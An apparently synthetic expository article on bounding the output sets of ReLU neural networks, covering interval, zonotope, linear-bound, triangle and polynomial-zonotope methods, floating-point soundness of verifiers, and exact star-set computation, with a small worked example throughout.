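# Outer and inner bounds on neural network output sets, compared with sampling and yes-or-no robustness checks

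## What an output set is and four ways to describe it

A neural network is a function that takes one list of numbers and returns another. The input may be the pixels of an image or the readings of a robot's sensors, and the output may be a score for each possible label, a predicted price or a steering command. Engineers usually test a network one input at a time, but they often know the input only roughly, because sensors have errors, lighting changes, and an attacker may alter an image within some limit. In such cases it makes sense to study a whole set of inputs at once and ask for the output set, which is the set of all outputs that the network produces from those inputs.

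Finding a neural network's exact output set usually takes too much computation, so researchers settle for a larger set guaranteed to contain it, a smaller set inside it, a finite sample of outputs, or a yes-or-no answer to one question about it.

### Networks, input sets and output sets

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to every component separately. Each component is a neuron, and the nonlinear function is its activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In symbols, with z₀ = x for the input and L layers in all,

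zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, L − 1, and f(x) = W_L z_{L−1} + b_L.

The last layer has no ReLU, so outputs can be negative. A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the highest output.

For a network f and a set of inputs X, the output set is f(X) = {f(x) : x in X}. Papers also call it the image, the reachable set or, as in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), the reach set. The most common X is a box around one known input, in which every pixel or feature can change by at most a small ε. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (Kopetzki and Günnemann, 2020) instead uses a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. A box is a special case in which each pixel varies independently, but other zonotopes can link pixels. For example,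 a generator with the same entry for every pixel brightens or darkens the whole picture.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

One tiny network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, so X is a square. Its two hidden neurons receive

s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂,

and its single output is y = ReLU(s) + ReLU(t).

Both s and t range over [−2, 2], but they cannot both be large at once, because |s| + |t| ≤ 2. This bound holds because |s| + |t| is the largest of s + t, s − t, −s + t and −s − t, which equal 2x₁, 2x₂, −2x₂ and −2x₁, and none of these exceeds 2 on the input square. In the plane of s and t, the square becomes a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2).

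ReLU(z) always lies between 0 and |z|, so y lies between 0 and |s| + |t|, and hence between 0 and 2. Every value in that range occurs, because the input (a, 0), with a between 0 and 1, gives s = t = a and y = 2a. The output set is therefore exactly [0, 2]. Both steps are needed because the first only rules out values outside [0, 2], and the second only shows that every value inside it occurs.

Both neurons in this network are unstable, which means that each one's input is negative at some points in X and positive at others. A neuron whose input is never negative passes it on unchanged, and one whose input is never positive returns zero. Such neurons act as linear functions over X, so all the difficulty comes from the unstable ones.

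### What each description can prove

An outer bound is a set O that contains the output set f(X), and an inner bound is a set I that f(X) contains, so I ⊆ f(X) ⊆ O. Researchers also call them over-approximations and under-approximations.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard form of a network property, which requires the output f(x) to lie in a permitted set P for every x in X. For a classifier that should keep the label a, P is the set of score vectors in which a scores higher than every other class. The property is true exactly when f(X) ⊆ P, so an outer bound O inside P proves it, because f(X) ⊆ O ⊆ P. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) proves the equivalent lemma that the network is safe if the outer bound does not touch the unsafe region. The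 test can be simple when a list of linear inequalities aᵀy ≤ b describes the safe outputs. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) then compares the highest value that the outer bound allows for each aᵀy with the corresponding b.

The implication does not run backwards. If O sticks out of P, the part that sticks out may contain no real output at all, and a solver that answers "violated" on that ground can be wrong, as Liu and colleagues point out. The price of a loose outer bound is silence about properties that are in fact true. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, report that overly loose bounds leave many safety properties without a proof. (There is one exception. If O lies entirely outside P, every output breaks the property, and the outer bound refutes it.)

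The inner bound I is normally used to disprove the property. Every point of I is a real output, so a single point of I outside P disproves the property. A single sampled input also does so if its output falls outside P. Samples alone cannot prove the property, because X contains infinitely many inputs and the untested ones could violate it unless we know more about how the network behaves between the tested points.

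Kopetzki and Günnemann use one formula for both arguments. For a predicted class a and a rival class b, they compute the smallest margin, (score of a) − (score of b), over a set of outputs. If the smallest margin over the outer bound is positive for every rival, the network classifies every input in the set as a. If the smallest margin over the inner bound is negative for some rival, the network assigns at least one input in the set to a different class.

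The claims above are about every input. The inner and outer bounds swap roles when the claim is that some input produces an output in a goal region. An inner bound that overlaps the region proves this claim, and an outer bound that doesn't overlap the region refutes it.

A yes-or-no check takes the property as its input and returns no set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form, which appears in the rules of an annual contest for verification programs. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A program may show that the property holds, produce a counterexample, or give up. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches the right decision, given enough time. When two programs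 disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it, because the organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it.

Computer rounding complicates even that check. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input condition exactly. If its output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it still earns full points, but it cannot count against another program's proof.

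We can use the small network to compare how much we learn from each description. Suppose one method returns the outer bound [0, 3] and another returns the inner bound [0.5, 1.5]. Three sampled inputs, (−0.4, 0.8), (0.5, 0) and (0.7, −0.2), give the outputs 0.4, 1 and 1.4.

| Property | Truth | Outer bound [0, 3] | Inner bound [0.5, 1.5] | Sample {0.4, 1, 1.4} | Sound and complete check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
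| y ≤ 3.2 | true | proves it | undecided | undecided | holds |
| y ≤ 2.5 | true | undecided | undecided | undecided | holds |
| y ≤ 1.8 | false | undecided | undecided | undecided | violated, e.g. at (1, 0) |
| y ≤ 1.45 | false | undecided | refutes it | undecided | violated |
| y ≤ 1.2 | false | undecided | refutes it | refutes it | violated |

Together, the two bounds prove every limit of 3 or more and refute every limit below 1.5. They leave the limits in between undecided. The complete check decides all five rows, but it needs a separate run for each, and someone has to choose the limits first.

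### Why output sets are often not convex

A ReLU network is continuous, so a connected input set always has a connected output set. With a single output, that set is an interval, so shape matters mainly when there are two or more outputs. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Boxes and zonotopes are convex, and they stay convex under the linear part of a layer, but ReLU can make them non-convex.

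A worked example from Kopetzki and Günnemann shows how ReLU can turn a convex set into a non-convex one. They take a zonotope in the plane with centre (6, 1) and generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5). It leans to the right, with a first coordinate that runs from 1 to 11 and a second from −2.5 to 4.5. ReLU leaves the first coordinate alone, since it is always positive, and moves every point below the horizontal axis straight up onto the axis. Because the zonotope leans, its lower part reaches as far left as 1, while its leftmost point on the axis is at 2. The output set therefore includes a line segment along the axis from (1, 0) to (2, 0) with nothing above it. The point (3, 2.25) is not in the output set, although it lies halfway between two points that are, (1, 0) and the upper left corner (5, 4.5).

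Strictly speaking, a single ReLU flattens rather than folds. Two neurons together make a true fold, because ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z| lays the negative half of a line on top of the positive half. Doing this for both coordinates of a plane lays all four quadrants on top of one another. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives this example and describes each hidden layer as a fold in the space of the previous layer's activations. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) traces the later history of the idea, including a comparison with folding paper. The comparison is a good one, because folding a rectangular sheet along a slanted crease through its middle often produces an outline with a notch. The next layer turns and stretches the folded sheet before creasing it again.

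A convex outer bound has to fill in every notch, and a convex inner bound has to leave something out. To follow the true shape, a method needs a union of several pieces. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, lists the poor fit of boxes to such sets among the main reasons why early tools for checking robot controllers suffered from large errors. (The survey also calls the output sets "non-contiguous", which cannot be right for a continuous network on a connected input set.)

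### Measuring the error of a bound

To say how good a bound is, one needs a distance between sets. The usual choice is the Hausdorff distance. Write d(a, B) for the distance from a point a to the nearest point of a set B. Then

d_H(A, B) = max{ largest d(a, B) over a in A, largest d(b, A) over b in B }.

If A is an estimate and B the true output set, the first part of the distance measures how far A extends beyond B, and the second measures how far B extends beyond A. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation. The first part is zero for an inner bound, and the second is zero for an outer bound. For intervals, the distance is the larger of the two endpoint errors. The outer bound [0, 3] is at distance 1 from the true set [0, 2], and the inner bound [0.5, 1.5] is at distance 0.5.

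Width and volume are the common alternatives. Width is the largest minus the smallest value of one output. It takes little compute and is easy to explain, but a notch may not affect it at all. Filling the notch in the flattened slab adds the triangle with corners (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 4.5). The widths stay at 10 and 4.5, even though the filled set contains points about 0.70 from the nearest real output.

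Volume reflects the triangle, which adds about 8 per cent to the area, but not the whisker, which has no area. An inner bound that omits the whisker therefore loses no area but has a Hausdorff error of 1. ReLU routinely produces flat pieces like this. Computing the volume of a zonotope also takes a lot of computation, and Kopetzki and Günnemann use the volume of the smallest enclosing box instead.

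The Hausdorff distance also has drawbacks. It measures only the worst point, so one long spike can make it large, and it depends on the units of the outputs. A more serious problem is that computing it requires knowing both sets. Xiang and colleagues rank outer bounds by their Hausdorff distance to the exact output set, which is a sound definition of "tighter" but can't be evaluated when the exact set is unknown.

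With both bounds, we can limit the error of each without knowing the exact set. Let g be the Hausdorff distance between the inner bound I and the outer bound O. Every point of O lies within g of some point of I, which is a real output, so the outer bound's error is at most g. Every real output lies in O, and therefore within g of I, so the inner bound's error is also at most g. This estimate is pessimistic. For [0.5, 1.5] and [0, 3], g is 1.5, while the true errors are 0.5 and 1.

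### Who needs the whole set

Users of a classifier often want to know whether its label stays the same, and a yes-or-no check can test this, but other networks have no label to check.

The extent of the output set matters most plainly for regression models, which predict a number. Kopetzki and Günnemann call such a model robust if, once inputs and outputs are on a common scale, no output's range is wider than the range of the inputs. The small network just passes this test, because its input and output ranges both have width 2. The outer bound [0, 3] alone is not enough to show this, because its width is 3.

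A neural network controller turns the state of a robot or vehicle into a command, a model of the physics turns the command into the next state, and the cycle repeats. To follow a set of possible states through several steps, the analyst must give the physics model the full set of commands, which a yes-or-no check doesn't provide. Errors also compound from step to step, so looseness that would be harmless in a single check can make the result too imprecise to be useful after several steps.

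An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, so its output set is a set of images. Kopetzki and Günnemann computed inner and outer bounds on such a set for an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, and reported how much each pixel's brightness could vary.

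## Outer bounds: carrying a set through the network layer by layer

The usual way to build an outer bound is to follow the input set through the network one step at a time. After each step, the method replaces the resulting set of values with a simpler shape that contains it, such as a box, and uses that shape as the input to the next step. Only some shapes represent how neurons depend on each other, and much of the looseness in the final bound comes from dependence that the shape leaves out.

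### Why sound steps make a sound whole

Write the network as f = f_K ∘ … ∘ f₁, where each fᵢ is one linear step or one ReLU step. Suppose each step has a rule Fᵢ that turns a set H into a set Fᵢ(H) containing fᵢ(H). Start with a set H₀ that contains X, and let Hᵢ = Fᵢ(Hᵢ₋₁).

Then Hᵢ contains every value that the first i steps can produce from X. This is true for i = 0. If it is true for i − 1, then any input in X leads to some value z in Hᵢ₋₁ after i − 1 steps. The next step sends z to fᵢ(z), which lies in fᵢ(Hᵢ₋₁) and therefore in Hᵢ. By induction, H_K contains the whole output set.

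*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) uses the result in this form to enclose the commands of a neural network controller. The proof does not guarantee that the enclosure is tight, since it would also hold for a rule that returned the whole space at every step.

### Intervals

Interval propagation stores two numbers per neuron, the lowest and highest values it might take. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, rewrite them at each linear layer as a centre μ and a radius r, and compute

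μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The absolute values appear because the worst case pushes each input to whichever end suits the sign of its weight. At a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The same rule works for any activation function that never decreases. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

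In the small network, x₁ and x₂ have centre 0 and radius 1, so s and t each have centre 0 and radius 2. ReLU turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2] for both neurons, so the bound on their sum is [0, 4]. The exact range is [0, 2].

Each of these ranges is exact up to the last addition. The error comes from storing the ranges of s and t separately. The possible pairs (s, t) fill a diamond of area 8, but the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2] has area 16 and includes the point s = t = 2, which would need x₁ = 2. The upper bound of 4 comes from that impossible point.

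The interval method can return too wide a range even when two terms cancel exactly. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a network that computes −x + x. The output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval method adds [−1, 0] to [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1].

Gowal and colleagues avoid one such loss at the end of the network by subtracting one class's row of weights from another's before computing bounds. Suppose a last hidden neuron h lies in [0, 2], and two class scores are h and h − 1. Bounding the scores separately gives [0, 2] and [−1, 1], which allow a difference anywhere from −1 to 3. Subtracting first cancels h, so the difference is exactly 1.

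Interval bounds are often too loose to prove much about ordinary networks. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have tight bounds by adding the interval bound to the training objective, starting with a tiny input set and slowly enlarging it. For handwritten digits whose pixels could each change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of test images without a proof of the correct label fell from a previous best of 19.32 per cent to 8.05 per cent. They used an exact solver for these final proofs, so the figures reflect the trained network more than the interval method. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that the method is sensitive to the training schedule and that finding a good schedule for each new data set takes extensive experiments.

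### Zonotopes

Zonotope propagation stores a centre c and a matrix G whose columns are the generators. Each point in the set is c + Gβ, where β lists the generators' multipliers. Each row of G belongs to one neuron. Two neurons that use the same entry of β vary together, and interval propagation discards this dependence.

A linear layer turns c into Wc + b and G into WG. This step is exact, because a linear function of a zonotope is another zonotope. In the −x + x example, the two rows cancel and the result is 0.

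At a ReLU, the method first needs the neuron's range, which is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G. If the range [l, u] has no negative part, the row stays as it is. If it has no positive part, the row becomes zero. For an unstable neuron, the standard rule uses the slope

λ = u / (u − l).

The gap between ReLU(z) and the line λz is zero at z = 0 and grows to u(1 − λ) at each end of the range. So ReLU(z) lies between the parallel lines λz and λz + u(1 − λ), which enclose it in a parallelogram. The method multiplies the neuron's centre and row by λ, adds η = u(1 − λ)/2 to the centre, and appends a new generator of size η for this neuron alone.

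In the small network, β₁ and β₂ stand for the two inputs, so s = β₁ + β₂ and t = β₁ − β₂. Both ranges are [−2, 2], which gives λ = 1/2 and η = 1/2. The two ReLU outputs become

0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂ + 0.5 + 0.5β₃ and 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂ + 0.5 + 0.5β₄.

Their sum is 1 + β₁ + 0.5β₃ + 0.5β₄, which ranges over [−1, 3]. The upper end is 3 rather than 4 because the β₂ terms cancel.

The remaining excess comes from β₃ and β₄, which represent the gaps between each ReLU and its sloping line. Those gaps depend on s and t, but in the zonotope they vary freely. Reaching 3 requires x₁ = 1 and both neurons to be on the top edges of their parallelograms. The top edge meets the true ReLU only at the ends of the range. With x₁ = 1, s reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1, which makes t equal to 0, where the top edge is one unit too high.

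The lower end is −1 because the parallelogram extends below zero, although a ReLU's output is never negative. Neither shape contains the other, as the textbook points out, so computing both can help. Here the overlap of [0, 4] and [−1, 3] is [0, 3].

The cost grows with depth because every unstable neuron adds a column to G. An image with 784 pixels that passes through three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, half of them unstable, ends up with 2,284 generators. Tools often cap the number by replacing the least important generators with a box that contains their combined effect. (RsO, the outer-bound method of Kopetzki and Günnemann, avoids the parallelogram altogether and cuts the zonotope along the quadrant boundaries.)

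### Linear bounds traced back to the input

A third family postpones the worst-case calculation until it reaches the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method of this kind called CROWN, and DeepPoly, published a year later, works in much the same way. For each neuron, the method stores its range [l, u] and two straight lines, one below the activation function and one above it. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, give the modern form for an unstable ReLU neuron:

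αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

To find an upper bound on an output, the method starts from the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of neurons. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line, which gives a linear function of the values before the ReLU. Substituting the previous linear layer turns this function into a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier. This process, called back-substitution, repeats until only the inputs remain. Linear layers lose no accuracy, because the substitution is exact and terms can cancel.

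At the end, the bound has the form aᵀx + c. For a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, its highest value is

aᵀx₀ + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + c.

Lower bounds work the same way with the two lines exchanged. The argument for soundness is similar to the earlier one, since every substitution replaces a quantity with one at least as large.

For the small network, the upper line is z/2 + 1 for both neurons, so

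y ≤ (s/2 + 1) + (t/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The lower bound depends on α. Using the same α for both neurons gives y ≥ αs + αt = 2αx₁, whose lowest value is −2α. With α = 1/2, the lines form the zonotope's parallelogram and the result is [−1, 3] again. With α = 0, the result is [0, 3].

Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On networks with up to seven layers of 1,024 neurons, this rule let them prove that input changes were harmless at sizes 19 to 26 per cent larger than an earlier method that always used parallel lines. On the small network, u and |l| are equal, so both choices give the same area and the rule picks α = 1, which gives [−2, 3]. Area is measured one neuron at a time, so it is only a rough guide to which line will give tighter output bounds. Björklund and colleagues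 instead adjust the slopes by gradient descent.

The lines require ranges for all earlier neurons, so the method has to repeat the backward pass for each layer in turn. Zhang and colleagues give a running time of O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons, and they report that the method takes about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. Reluplex, an exact solver of the time, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons.

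### The triangle relaxation

A single lower line is a compromise, since ReLU(z) is at least 0 and also at least z. Keeping both facts gives the triangle relaxation:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU over [l, u], so no convex bound on one neuron alone can beat it. The price is that the final bound no longer has a closed formula. A solver must find the largest and smallest outputs that satisfy all the inequalities, which is a linear program. Linear programs take polynomial time, but Zhang and colleagues found that solving one for every neuron was orders of magnitude slower than back-substitution. (Star sets also keep linear inequalities alongside a centre and generators, and are mainly useful for exact computation.)

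On the small network, the triangle gives the bounds [0, 3]. It keeps the link between s and t through the inputs, which rules out s = t = 2. The upper bound of 3 is reached at inputs such as (1, 0), where s = t = 1 and the true output is 2. The triangle allows each ReLU to return 1.5 there, because the point (1, 1.5) lies on the line between (−2, 0) and (2, 2).

That mixture is valid for either neuron alone, but not for both at once. If s = 2 for three quarters of the mixture and t = 2 for three quarters, then both are 2 for at least half of it, and no input makes both equal 2. A convex bound on the two neurons together would exclude this case and give the exact upper limit of 2. Such joint bounds take more computation, and they are part of the wider question of how tight an outer bound can be.

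| Method | Result | Width | Hausdorff error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | 4 | 2 | about two runs of the network |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | 4 | 1 | a matrix that gains a column per unstable neuron |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [−2, 3] | 5 | 2 | a backward pass for each layer |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [0, 3] | 3 | 1 | a backward pass for each layer |
| Triangle | [0, 3] | 3 | 1 | a linear program for each bound |
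| Exact | [0, 2] | 2 | 0 | by hand here, rarely feasible |

The ranking depends on the measure. The interval and zonotope bounds are equally wide, but the zonotope has half the Hausdorff error because its excess is split between the two ends.

### How errors build up over layers

The wrapping effect occurs when a method repeatedly encloses a set in a shape that doesn't fit it. Each enclosure adds points that aren't in the set, and the method carries them through the next layer along with the set itself.

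Rotation shows most clearly how interval bounds lose precision. If a linear layer turns a square by 45 degrees, and the biases keep every neuron positive so that ReLU changes nothing, the smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the original. Each further layer of this kind widens the box by the same factor. After eight layers the square has made a full turn, but the box is 16 times as wide and covers 256 times the area. A zonotope turns with the square and has no error. Intervals lose precision in the same way in the first layer of the small network, which turns a square into a diamond that they then enclose in a box.

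Zonotopes and linear bounds still introduce errors at unstable neurons, and an early error can cause a later one. Suppose the small network has one more neuron, which computes ReLU(y). The true y is never negative, so this neuron outputs y unchanged. But the zonotope's range for y is [−1, 3], so the neuron is treated as unstable and a generator is added. The new value is 0.75y + 0.375 + 0.375β₅. If a later layer subtracts y from ReLU(y), the true result is always 0, but the zonotope's range is [−0.75, 1]. With the triangle's range of [0, 3], the neuron would have counted as stable and the difference would have been 0.

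Capping the number of generators brings back some of the box's problem, because the replacement box forgets how the dropped generators linked the neurons.

Training can reduce the build-up here too. Wendl and colleagues penalise the width of a controller's output zonotope in the training objective. This let them verify the controllers for input errors up to nine times larger than with standard training.

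### Curved sets

A polynomial zonotope can bend, which an ordinary one cannot, because it lets the multipliers appear as powers and products. In the notation of Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026), it is the set of all points

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ · …) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ Hⱼ,

where every α and β lies between −1 and 1. The method stores the centre c, the two lists of generators G and H, and a table E of whole-number exponents. With one α, the points (α, α²) form an arc of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent. A linear layer still acts exactly, by multiplying the centre and the generators. At a ReLU, the method can replace the function with a polynomial and add a generator for the error.

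On the small network, a quadratic halves the error. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) always lies within 1/8 of z/2 + z²/4 + 1/8. Adding the two neurons and using s² + t² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² gives

y = x₁ + x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 + e, with e between 0 and 1/2.

This ranges over [−0.5, 2.5], compared with [−1, 3] for the ordinary zonotope. The minimum occurs when x₁ = −1 in two terms at once, so bounding each term separately gives the looser range [−1, 2.5]. Finding the exact range of a polynomial over a box is hard in general, so tools often use an estimate and lose part of the improvement over the ordinary zonotope.

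Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried quadratic bounds in CROWN. The final maximisation became non-convex unless they used quadratic bounds on only one side.

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues applied polynomial zonotopes to analog neural networks, which compute with electric currents instead of digital numbers. Small manufacturing differences change the circuit's weights, so the weights must be treated as a set. The team found that two properties of the transistors explained most of the variation, and fitted a cubic polynomial in those two properties to each of the 64 possible weight values. The same two properties affect every layer, and polynomial zonotopes can preserve this dependence between layers because two sets can be multiplied while sharing the same α's.

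The usual alternative is to simulate many randomly varied circuits. For a small convolutional network that reads digits, 1,000 simulations took 23.4 hours, while the enclosure took 3.37 seconds after a one-off setup of 12 minutes. Across four networks, the enclosures contained between 97.8 and 99.5 per cent of the simulated outputs. They missed the rest because the team limited each property to three standard deviations from its normal value and fitted the model to data, so the enclosures are outer bounds for the model but only approximate ones for the circuit.

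In one example using a data set of iris flowers, the polynomial zonotope proved the label and an ordinary zonotope did not. The comparison slightly favours the polynomial zonotope, because the team also had to simplify the circuit model to a linear one for the ordinary zonotope. Tighter enclosures could not make up for large variation in the circuits themselves. For the network that classifies breast tumours, the share of inputs with a proven correct label fell from 95 per cent at two standard deviations to 27 per cent at three.

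### Rounding in the calculation of the bound

The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 and 0.004 to get an upper bound. The true sum is 1.004, but ordinary rounding returns 1.00. That bound is too low, and a verifier using it would wrongly conclude that the output never exceeds 1.002.

The standard fix is directed rounding, in which the program rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. The machine above then returns 1.01, which is looser but correct. Zonotopes need more care because several neurons share each generator, and rounding one coefficient up would distort the link between them. A sound program instead adds up the possible rounding errors and puts the total in a new generator.

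Many tools skip this. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (July 2026), Tsao and Talbot ran several leading verifiers on nine problems with their built-in counterexample searches switched off. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, wrongly reported two networks as safe when it ran on an ordinary processor, and so did the graphics-card version of PyRAT, another verifier. At the 2025 verification contest, with the searches switched on, α,β-CROWN had answered every problem in the same benchmark correctly, so the searches had been hiding the flaw.

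PyRAT does use directed rounding on ordinary processors, but when run on them it finished only one of the nine problems within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, combines directed rounding with intervals and a search on the graphics card. It gave no wrong answers but solved only two problems.

ReLU causes no rounding error, since it returns either its input or zero, but rounding in other activation functions can break the interval method. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, a smooth function that never decreases in exact arithmetic, does decrease in places when computed with 32-bit numbers. Its outputs at the two ends of an interval may then fail to bound its outputs for inputs in between.

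### Rounding in the network itself

Even a perfectly calculated bound may not hold for the deployed network, because the proof treats the network as a mathematical function and ignores the rounding that happens when it runs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) demonstrated this problem early, with inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the mathematical function, and practically sound if it bounds every output of the running program. They show that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound, because the program may add numbers in a different order. For example, adding 512 ones, then adding 2⁵³ and subtracting it again, gives 512 with 64-bit floating-point numbers, and an interval calculation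 in the same order returns only 512. If the program starts with 2⁵³ instead, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the final result is 0, which is outside the bound. Graphics cards often change the order to save time. Directed rounding doesn't help here, because the interval already bounds the mathematical sum correctly.

The team hid sums of this kind in digit classifiers. One network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers but only 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers, and a second network was accurate only with 32-bit numbers. The team gave each verifier the network that failed at the precision the verifier did not use, and all eight verifiers missed the backdoor. They also missed the hardest backdoor based on the order of addition, although it never switched on in the environments the team tried.

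Those networks were built to deceive, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary ones. The verifier computes in exact fractions and assumes that the network does too. In three normally trained image classifiers, the search found false proofs only for input changes of about two millionths or less, far below the usual sizes. Murray then added huge biases to one layer of the digit classifier and cancelled them in the next. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but 24 of the 9,549 certified test images now had false certificates. The same change produced 370 false certificates on a network for colour photographs. For a network from a trusted source, then, rounding mostly matters when a proof succeeds by a very small margin. If the weights came from an untrusted source, a proof in exact arithmetic is much weaker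 evidence.

There are two main repairs. Szász and colleagues note that if the program always adds in the same known order and precision, interval propagation in that order, with the same rounding rules, is practically sound. Otherwise, one can find an upper limit δ on the difference between the mathematical and computed outputs over the whole input set, and widen the outer bound by δ on each side. For the small network, [0, 3] would become [−δ, 3 + δ]. Murray's certifier uses the second approach.

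The effect of accounting for rounding error depends heavily on the numerical precision and the method. Murray measured the share of colour photographs that the network classified correctly and the verifier certified. For GPUPoly, a fast version of DeepPoly, sound accounting for 32-bit rounding cut this share from 41.26 per cent to at most 3.00 per cent, because the method widens its bounds to allow for rounding at every multiplication and the widening compounds. The share for Murray's certifier, which adds one error term at the end, fell from 35.95 to 27.52 per cent. With 64-bit numbers, neither method's share fell.

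The two networks can also differ because engineers usually export a trained network to another file format before they verify it, and the conversion can change what the network computes. *TorchLean* (2026) proposes a single shared definition for running and verifying the network, so that such a change can't go unnoticed. *Azkaban* (2026) deals with proofs that keep the weights secret. The cryptography behind these proofs relies on coarser arithmetic, which makes rounding errors worse, so the system uses interval operations designed to stay sound in that arithmetic.

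In principle, exact reasoning about a network need not be much harder when its arithmetic is rounded. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that checking linear properties of networks with finite-precision arithmetic is in NP, as it is with exact arithmetic.

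## Exact output sets and what they cost

The methods in the previous section enclose the values at each layer in one simple shape, which loses accuracy where an unstable neuron bends the set. An exact method cuts the set at each bend and passes the pieces through the rest of the network separately. This introduces no error, but each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces.

### One polytope for each activation pattern

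A polytope, such as a box or a zonotope, is a bounded set defined by a finite list of linear inequalities. An activation pattern lists which ReLU neurons are on (passing their input through) and which are off (returning zero).

The inputs in a polytope X that produce a given pattern also form a polytope. The first hidden layer receives W₁x + b₁, so requiring one of its neurons to be on or off puts one linear inequality on x. Once we know which neurons are on, the layer's output is also a linear function of x (plus a constant), so the second layer's requirements are again linear inequalities on x. The same holds for every later layer. On the resulting polytope, called a linear region of the network, the whole network is a single function f(x) = Ax + a. The image of each linear region under its function is another polytope, and the output set is the union of these images over all patterns.

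The small network with y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has four patterns, which cut the input square along its diagonals.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Corners of the input region | y on the region | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2x₁ | [0, 2] |
| on | off | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | [0, 2] |
| off | on | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | x₁ − x₂ | [0, 2] |
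| off | off | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | {0} |

The union is [0, 2], as before. Any one of the first three regions would have given the full answer, but this isn't known in advance, so an exact method has to process all four.

With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ patterns, and often far fewer occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Ten neurons give at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns occur.

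### Star sets

To carry out this computation, we need a way to store a polytope that makes it easy both to transform and to cut. Zonotopes are easy to transform, but half a zonotope is usually not a zonotope. A star set fixes this by allowing extra inequalities on the multipliers. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*, define a star by a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are the generators, and a predicate P, which is a list of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. The star is the set

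{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

A zonotope is the special case in which P says only that each multiplier lies between −1 and 1.

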